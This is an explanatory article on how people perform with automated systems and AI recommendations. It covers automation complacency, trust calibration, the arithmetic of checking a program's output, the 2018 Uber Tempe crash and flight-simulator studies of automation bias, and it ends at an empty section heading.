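# How people perform with automated systems, and what it means for the design of machine recommendations

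## What changes when a machine does part of the work

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people perform when a machine does part of a task. It belongs to human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that deals with how people use equipment. Early research mostly studied pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants. The same questions now arise with software that learns from data and advises professionals. One program marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, another estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, and a chat assistant suggests a diagnosis or a block of code. Each of these outputs is a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject.

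*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone. It adds that the pair often does worse than the better of the two would alone. A hospital that gives a good doctor an even better program may therefore get better results than the doctor would alone, but worse results than the program would.

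### The work that remains

The best-known explanation of that shortfall is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which considers industrial plants where a computer holds temperatures and flows at their targets while an operator watches from a control room. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they suit a person. Automating the easy parts of the job also makes the difficult parts harder.

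The operator still has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do this job may be a novice again, because fine timing deteriorates without use. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the situation needs unusual actions, and clumsy control adds to the workload.

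Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would have no way to acquire the same skills. Automation can cause what is now called deskilling, the loss of an ability a person once had, and it can also interfere with skill formation, the acquisition of an ability in the first place. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation.

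Watching looks like the easier duty, but Bainbridge thought it close to impossible. Laboratory studies going back to 1950 had found that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does little good, since people can copy figures into it without taking them in. (Researchers later gave the name automation complacency to monitoring a machine less than the situation calls for.)

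A company installs a computer because it controls the process faster than a person could, using more measurements and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's decisions.

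The most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that was impractical. She wanted the training to emphasize general strategies, since operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a leak, for example, can keep the readings normal until the leak is beyond control.

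The paper supports its argument with scattered studies but does not test it. A control room also differs from a clinic, because a doctor whose program reads scans makes a decision on every case, whereas a plant operator may wait months for an event. Bainbridge discussed computer advice briefly. She expected people who follow advice to react more slowly than people who have worked out the action themselves, and to get no practice in thinking. She cited an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Yet Ephrath and Young had found that an autopilot improved control in a cockpit simulator, where the pilot had many things to attend to, which suggested to her that help is most useful when workload is high.

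Norman (1989) offered a rival diagnosis in *The "Problem" of Automation*, arguing that the trouble comes from inappropriate feedback and interaction and that "overautomation" is the wrong name for it. Both accounts fit the hidden leak, which a better display could reveal. They differ over practice, because even an informative display doesn't give an operator hours at the controls.

### Which part the machine does

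"Automation" covers very different divisions of labour. An older scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent.

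A driver crossing a city to reach an appointment can have machines do different amounts of the work. If only acquisition is automated, a phone gathers its own position and the speeds of other cars and shows them on a map, but the driver still has to work out how a slow stretch will affect the journey. If analysis is automated too, the phone predicts an arrival time for each of three routes, and the driver picks one. If the choice is also automated, the phone highlights a single route. At the last stage, action, the car steers itself along the route while the driver sits behind the wheel.

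If a burst water main closes a street and the traffic data do not yet include it, a driver who is comparing streets on a map may already be thinking about alternatives. A driver who is following a highlighted line has less reason to, and one in a self-steering car must first notice the problem and then take the wheel. The degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does across the four stages, therefore affects both how much the person normally does and how much they must take over when something goes wrong. The size of that effect in practice has to be measured.

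Most recommendations belong to the middle two stages, analysis and choice. For example, a risk score is a form of analysis, while a suggested diagnosis is a choice that the doctor may refuse. A designer can therefore reduce the machine's part without removing the machine, for instance by showing the arrival times for three routes instead of recommending one.

Some researchers doubt how much such schemes help. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often disagree with observations in real settings. It is safer to use the four stages to describe a design than to predict how people will behave with it.

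### Relying too much or too little

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. People can fail to use a good machine or rely too much on a poor one, and in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for this. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. One such bias, automation bias, is using a machine's output instead of checking other available information. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is, and when a fault is rare enough, most alarms from even a good detector are false.

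Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the technology. Bainbridge similarly described operators being left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. This matters when deciding what to fix after an accident, because an operator who ignored an alarm may have been responding sensibly to one that was usually wrong.

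Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A questionnaire that finds high trust in a program is therefore weak evidence of what its users will do.

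Lee and See's central idea is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and it can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's capability, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

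Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in particular situations. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes higher from lower capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. Suppose the driver's phone predicts arrival times very well on main roads but badly in a district full of roadworks. A driver who trusts it moderately everywhere is calibrated on average, but will rely on it too little on the main roads and too much among the roadworks.

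People base this trust on how the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Lee and See thought that trust based on only one of these would be fragile. Past performance is usually the easiest of the three to show with a recommendation and the least specific, because an overall success rate is the same for every case.

### When checking a machine pays

For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic shows how good a checker has to be. Suppose a program labels photographs of skin as cancer or not cancer, and a doctor accepts or overturns each label. Let *p* be the share of labels that are right. Let *R* be the share of right labels that the doctor accepts, and *W* the share of wrong labels that the doctor accepts. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong label always produces the right one, so

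final accuracy = *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*)

The term *pR* is the share of labels that are right and that the doctor keeps, and (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*) is the share that are wrong and that the doctor corrects. Perfectly calibrated reliance would be *R* = 1 and *W* = 0. A high *W* is over-reliance, and a low *R* is under-reliance.

A doctor who corrects many of a program's errors can still make the final labels less accurate. For example, a program might label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a doctor might accept 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. The doctor would then correct 40 wrong labels but overturn 45 right ones, leaving 895 correct, slightly fewer than the program gets alone. Because right labels are nine times as common as wrong ones, even a small rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh the corrections.

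Checking pays when corrections outnumber mistaken overrides:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *W*) > *p*(1 − *R*)

In the example, the doctor must correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong labels, so *W* has to fall below 0.55. At *W* = 0.40, the final accuracy would be 0.915. The doctor could also leave *W* at 0.60 and overturn fewer than 40 of the 900 right labels. The requirement quickly gets stricter as the program improves, as the table shows with the doctor's *R* kept at 0.95.

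| Program's accuracy (*p*) | Share of wrong labels the doctor must correct | *W* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | more than 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | more than 45% | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | more than 95% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | impossible | none |

If a program is right 99% of the time, a doctor who corrects all its errors but also overturns more than about 1% of its correct labels will be less accurate than the program alone. Peh and colleagues therefore insist that a test of how well people check a program's output must measure both how often they catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Someone who rejected everything would score well on a test that counted only caught errors.

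Accepting every label would raise the doctor's score to 0.90, but researchers don't consider this good reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes users who always follow an accurate system as merely complying with it, since they are not telling right advice from wrong. The difference matters in practice because a program's accuracy can change. If the program moves to a clinic with different patients and its accuracy drops to 0.70, a doctor who accepts everything scores 0.70, while the imperfect checker from the example scores 0.785. That checker scores higher than the program alone whenever the program is right less than eight times in nine.

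The formula also counts all errors equally, although some medical errors do more harm than others. If the doctor's 40 corrections caught cancers the program had missed, and the 45 mistaken overrides led only to extra biopsies, a hospital might accept the lower score. The formula compares the pair only with the program alone, so it doesn't show whether the program helped the doctor. A doctor who would have scored 0.85 without help does better with the program, even though the pair scores slightly lower than the program alone.

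Measured rates can be much lower than those in the example. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which random guessing would be right half the time. When the recommendation came with a predicted outcome, participants followed 83.8% of right recommendations and overrode 29.1% of wrong ones. By the formula, people with those rates improve on the machine's accuracy only if the machine is right less than about 64% of the time.

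*R* and *W* don't separate reliance from agreement, though, because a doctor who had already reached the same answer "accepts" the label without relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one, and leaves reliance undefined when the two agree.

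Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied disagreements between people and AI in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin lesions to faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Applied to a single pool of 100 cases, these averages imply that people would get roughly 69 right unaided and 73 or 74 with advice, while the AI alone would get 77. In some of the datasets, however, people with advice did beat the AI.

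Two different faults could produce such a result, and Berger and colleagues separate them with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell a signal from noise. Here the hit rate is the share of right advice that people adopt when they disagree with it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they adopt. Writing *z* for the conversion of a share into a position on the normal curve, they calculate

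*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

*d′* measures how well people discriminate between right and wrong advice, and *c* measures their general reluctance to take any. With a hit rate of 0.34 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63, so these people discriminated weakly and were also too reluctant to change their minds. The best remedy differed between datasets. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people would have gained simply by taking more advice. In another on book reviews, the AI and people were both accurate, and people already had little bias for or against taking advice, so only a large improvement in discrimination would have helped much.

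Berger and colleagues also tried a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, so no one has to judge advice. When the two answers differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Across the ten datasets, this raised accuracy by 4.45 percentage points over giving advice, but it required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Unaided people often err on the same cases as a machine, which limits how many of the machine's errors any human check can catch.

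## Watching a machine that rarely fails

The arithmetic of checking is based on a person looking at every case. But pilots and plant operators usually have other work to do, and an automatic system may give no sign when it misses a fault. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how often people notice such misses.

### The 1993 experiment

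Forty people in two experiments used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, each person had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four engine gauges. An automatic system did most of this, and the person had to back it up.

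*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the procedure of this first experiment, which had 24 participants. Every ten-minute block contained sixteen faults, each of which moved a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. If the automatic system caught the fault, a red light came on and the system corrected it in four seconds. If the system missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

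In one group, reliability was constant. The system caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for half of the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, the system alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the target and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

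People caught 33% of the system's misses when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later block. The gauges were not especially hard to read. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, gives a detection rate of about 75% for people who monitored the gauges manually while also doing the other two tasks.

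Parasuraman and colleagues had expected the groups to differ, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people often form a fixed view of something when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens each time they encounter it in the same way. A machine that always performs the same way gives its user no reason to reconsider. The researchers had not expected the level of reliability to matter so little. People whose system missed two faults per block caught a similar share of the misses to people whose system missed seven, so the variable group's advantage did not come from seeing more misses.

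These rates also show when the automatic system was worth having. If *r* is the share of faults the system catches and *h* is the share of its misses that the person catches, then together they catch

*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*

With *h* at 0.33, the pair catches about 92% of faults when *r* is 0.875 and about 71% when *r* is 0.5625. People working by hand caught 75%. The more reliable system improved on that even though people monitored it badly, but with the less reliable one the pair did slightly worse than a person alone.

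### Where the attention goes

The 33% detection rate appeared only when the gauges were automated and people also had other tasks to do by hand. In the second experiment, where the gauges were the only task, people caught nearly all the misses, whether reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that laziness did not cause the low rate, since lazy people would have had no more reason to make an effort in the second experiment than in the first.

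*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives a general account based on this and later work. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, people attend to the manual tasks, where performance drops as soon as their attention lapses. The review found the effect in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it.

A small change in how often people check the gauges could greatly change how many faults they catch. Each fault the machine missed stayed on the screen for ten seconds. If one glance is enough to reveal a fault, someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch a third of them, and someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch 83%, though both could be working hard the whole time.

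The manual-task scores fit the attention account less well. If the constant-reliability group had moved attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, it should have done those tasks better than the variable group, but tracking and fuel scores did not differ. Perhaps an extra glance every few seconds makes too little difference to show up in an error score averaged over ten minutes. The contrast between one task and three is better evidence for the attention account than the manual scores are.

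That contrast also helps explain why an earlier study looked for complacency and didn't find it. In the study, described by Prinzel (2002) in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people do a simulated air traffic control task with or without an automatic aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed twice in two hours. People responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that the session was too short and that the participants had only one task. Since complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in their own study, the single task is the more convincing explanation.

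Real failures are usually much rarer than two in ten minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People with several tasks missed the failure more often than people who had only the gauges to watch, and they missed it more often near the end of the session than near the beginning. People in the 1993 single-task experiment may have caught nearly every failure partly because failures came regularly enough to keep them expecting another.

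People might have missed faults because the gauges were at the edge of the screen and they were looking elsewhere. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested this by moving the gauges to the centre. According to Prinzel, people still monitored poorly when reliability was constant and well when it varied. In this experiment, putting the display where users were already looking was not enough to prevent poor monitoring.

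Flying experience helped but did not prevent the decline. Morrison's collection compares eight pilots with twelve non-pilots. The pilots caught about 70% of faults when working by hand, and about 55% of the faults the automated system missed. They did better overall than the non-pilots, but eight pilots are too few to show how much protection experience gives.

### Handing the task back for a while

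If people stop attending to a task because a machine does it, doing it themselves for a while might restore their attention. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this over three half-hour sessions with the same three tasks. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then returned them to the automatic system. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. A control group had automated gauges throughout.

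All the groups caught few of the machine's misses in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes. According to an early account in Morrison's collection, they caught about 60% of misses in the next block, against roughly 30% for the control group. The advantage shrank over the following blocks, so a designer would have to repeat the manual period to keep the benefit. Handing the task back only to people chosen by their past performance gave no clear advantage over handing it back to everyone.

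Shorter periods of automation seem to do little harm. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, with manual work before and after. People did the other two tasks better during the automated periods, though this benefit declined with practice, and they performed no worse when they resumed the automated task by hand. But in preliminary results from Morrison's collection, performance fell as control of the tracking task switched more often between person and machine, over a range of three to ten switches in 20 minutes.

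In these studies, people resumed manual control of a simple task they could already do. The manual periods renewed their attention within a single afternoon, but the results provide little evidence about whether such periods would preserve a difficult manual skill over years.

### Is complacency a useful concept?

The word "complacency" came into this research from aviation safety. The coding manual for NASA's incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction that may result in poor vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The 1993 experiment measured missed faults rather than self-satisfaction, which is a state of mind. Nearly ten years later, Prinzel wrote that researchers agreed complacency was a serious problem but had little consensus on what it was or how to measure it.

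In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk label, which replaces one broad description with another instead of breaking the behaviour into measurable processes. They also argued that investigators can apply the label after any accident in which a person failed to notice something, so no accident could count against it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 that experiments support concepts of this kind. The 1993 study supports them to some extent, because the predicted difference between constant and variable reliability could have failed to appear. Dekker's criticism still holds when an accident report infers complacency from the accident alone. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates human performance on a computer, describes the conditions that produce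 and prevent complacency as empirically well understood but lacking a strong psychological theory.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) made the more precise objection that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can look at everything at once, so a sensible person checks a reliable instrument only now and then. Even someone who checks at the optimal rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out that rate and show that the person checked less often. The objection applies strongly to the 1993 experiment, where the researchers had told people to concentrate on the other two tasks.

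In the experiment, the variable group caught far more of the faults the system missed without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so the constant group could apparently have checked more with little harm to those tasks. The optimal rate of checking should also have been higher when the system missed seven faults per block than when it missed two. Since people caught similar shares of the missed faults in both cases, at least one group was probably not checking at the optimal rate.

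In a later experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave people a diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant and recorded which readings they looked at before accepting its diagnosis. This method measures checking even when nothing goes wrong. People looked at fewer readings than they needed to verify the diagnosis, although those who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more. Full verification is a very strict standard, however, because checking everything takes up much of the time the aid was meant to save. How much people should check depends on how serious errors are as well as how often they occur.

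### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself along mapped routes, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

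The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The driving system kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
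|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
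| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system gave the operator no warning. After that, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It could not, so it planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

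The operator's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash.

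About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Her harder task was to notice a failure without an alert, on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, and it attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that the pedestrian was impaired by drugs and crossed away from a crosswalk.

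Uber had removed several safeguards that did not depend on one person's attention. It had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they found operators using their phones, and the company had disciplined 18 for it in less than a year.

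The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Dekker's objection is partly persuasive here, since people also use phones while driving ordinary cars, and a single crash can't show how much the automation added to her distraction. The participants in the 1993 experiment were also busy with tasks the researchers had assigned, whereas the operator's main task was to supervise the car and she chose her own distraction. The video is better evidence than the NTSB's label because it shows how little she was checking for most of the trip, including the many minutes when nothing went wrong.

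After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second suppression, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Most of these changes either check the operator's attention or reduce how much depends on it, whereas Uber had previously relied mainly on training and a rule against phones.

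### Recommendations that are nearly always right

Some programs recommend something on every case, such as a diagnosis, so the user always sees an answer, but many produce output only when they find something. If a program marks suspicious patches on X-rays, an unmarked image is like the green "OK" light, since there may be nothing there or the program may have missed something. Missing a problem because the machine did not point it out is called an omission error, and a doctor with a long list of images has other work competing for attention.

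This may matter little while the machine works well. Suppose a program finds 99% of tumours, and a doctor catches its misses at one of the two detection rates from the 1993 experiment. Together with the program, the inattentive doctor finds 99.3% of tumours and the attentive doctor finds 99.8%. If a new scanner then reduces the program's rate to 70%, the combined figures fall to 80% and 95%. Good average results can therefore hide a weak human check until the program gets worse and the hospital needs that check. Real doctors may do better or worse than these rates, so a hospital that relies on doctors as a safeguard should measure how many of the program's misses they catch.

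Such a test has to take place under a normal workload. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly everything, so doctors who did nothing but check the program during a trial would probably do much better than they would in a busy clinic. A hospital could mix cases the program is known to have missed in with ordinary ones, with precautions to protect patients, and count how many of the misses doctors find.

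Designers can also give users some cases without a recommendation. The studies of returned tasks suggest doing this regularly, because the benefit faded within the hour, but in periods long enough to avoid constant switching. A program could also tell users which kinds of case it handles badly, so that they have a reason to look harder at those cases. That would be more sensible than making the program less reliable to copy the variable condition, but these experiments didn't test whether it would raise detection as much as changing reliability did in 1993.

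When a program can detect its own uncertainty, it should warn the user early enough for them to act. Uber's system changed its classification of the woman repeatedly for several seconds, but the operator heard nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact. A warning at each change might have produced many false alarms, which is why Uber held back. But a designer who suppresses warnings needs another safeguard for the cases they would have caught, and a person who has watched the machine succeed for months is a poor one.

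## Following wrong advice in a simulated cockpit

In the gauge-monitoring experiments, the automatic system could fail only by missing something. Many programs also recommend actions, and sometimes the recommendations are wrong. Researchers call it a commission error when a person follows wrong advice that other available information contradicts. In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured omission and commission errors in a single experiment. The information needed to reject the advice was always on the same screen. Skitka describes this experiment and four that followed it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

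### One hundred events

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a personal computer. As in the 1993 experiment, they tracked a moving target with a joystick and watched four gauges. They also pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. If one gauge went into its red zone, they pressed the button for that gauge, and if three did so together, they pressed a reset button. The map and gauges produced 100 events in all that required a button press.

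Half the students had an automated aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, it failed to announce six, gave wrong advice on another six, and handled the other 88 properly. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew which source to believe.

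Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of only 0.18 of them, so the events were easy enough to see. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student never followed it, and almost a quarter followed it every time.

Even so, the students with the aid gave more correct responses over the whole experiment, 88.67 against 83.68. The table shows where the difference came from. Some of its entries are calculated from the averages and totals in Skitka's report.

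| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event and gave right advice | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, users gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. (The perfect score in the third row may come from the scoring, since students without an aid could not follow its advice. If so, the table slightly understates the benefit.) An experiment that reported only the twelve failures would have made a useful aid look harmful. Each failure lost about four times as many correct responses as each success gained, so at these rates the aid would be worth having as long as it handled more than about 80% of events properly. That assumes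 people would behave the same way with a less reliable aid.

The total also shows that the students added little to the aid. A machine that carried out the aid's advice would have scored 88. The students made up for between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events on which it was right, so the corrections and the new mistakes almost cancelled out, as in the arithmetic of checking.

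Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors well. Afterwards, the students estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its advice was right, when both figures were 94%. They thought it failed about three times as often as it did, but still followed wrong advice on two occasions out of three. Telling them the true error rate would have given them a reason to rely on the aid more. This is a clear case of the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See described, although the students gave their estimates at the end and might have trusted the aid more at the start.

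Students who thought the aid had given more wrong advice made fewer errors. Suspicion may have made them careful, but it could equally be that careful students noticed more of the wrong advice, since someone who follows advice without checking it never finds out that it was wrong. The students who made the most commission errors tended to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the events.

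The main lesson for designers is that putting the evidence on the same screen as the advice does not ensure that people use it. The students had perfectly reliable gauges a few inches from the aid's messages, and they knew the gauges were reliable. They were also busy keeping an aircraft on target.

### A second person, a warning and a lesson

Skitka's second study tested an obvious safeguard, having somebody else watch, by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

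The study also tested training and a prompt as ways to get crews to check the aid's advice. In training, some crews learned that they could verify the advice against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned that they had to verify it, and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

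None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Commission errors averaged 3.25 out of six, and neither the second person nor the word "Verify" had a significant effect on them. The explanation of the errors did reduce commission errors, to an average of 2.59 among crews who received it, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could check.

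A study of 96 crews could have missed a small benefit from a second person, and a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more. But co-pilots, like most colleagues, have other work, so the result is a reason not to expect too much from a second operator like the one Uber restored to its test cars. The failure of the "Verify" label is easier to understand, because the label appeared on both right and wrong recommendations and so didn't help people decide which ones to doubt. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness.

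Managers might instead hold people responsible for the outcome. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998) and found that making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, however, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check.

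*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later, more encouraging experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed this difference. Given the two results, a hospital or an airline has little reason to assume that having people sign for each recommendation they accept will make them examine the evidence.

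### Not looking, or not believing

People can make a commission error because they never look at the gauge, or because they look but give more weight to the computer's advice. A more prominent gauge would help only in the first case. Skitka tried to distinguish the two with written scenarios that gave readers both the gauge reading and the computer's advice.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. The students chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, with different reliability figures for each and with an airport either near or far away. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.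 There was also no general preference for the computer in two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to look at the evidence, rather than looking at it and then discounting it. She found this encouraging because designers can make evidence conspicuous more easily than they can change how people weigh it. But the argument is indirect, because the students who read the scenarios had no aircraft to keep on target, and before each choice the researchers told them how reliable both sources were.

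People in the car and power station scenarios also showed a different bias, toward action. They tended to act when either source called for it, even if the other implied that nothing was wrong. The tendency was strongest when acting was safe or when doing nothing might be disastrous. In the flight simulation, the wrong advice was always to do something, while the gauges generally called for no response or a different one. Some of the commission errors there may have come from a preference for acting when in doubt, which a wrong recommendation to do nothing would not trigger.

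### Three routes to the same error

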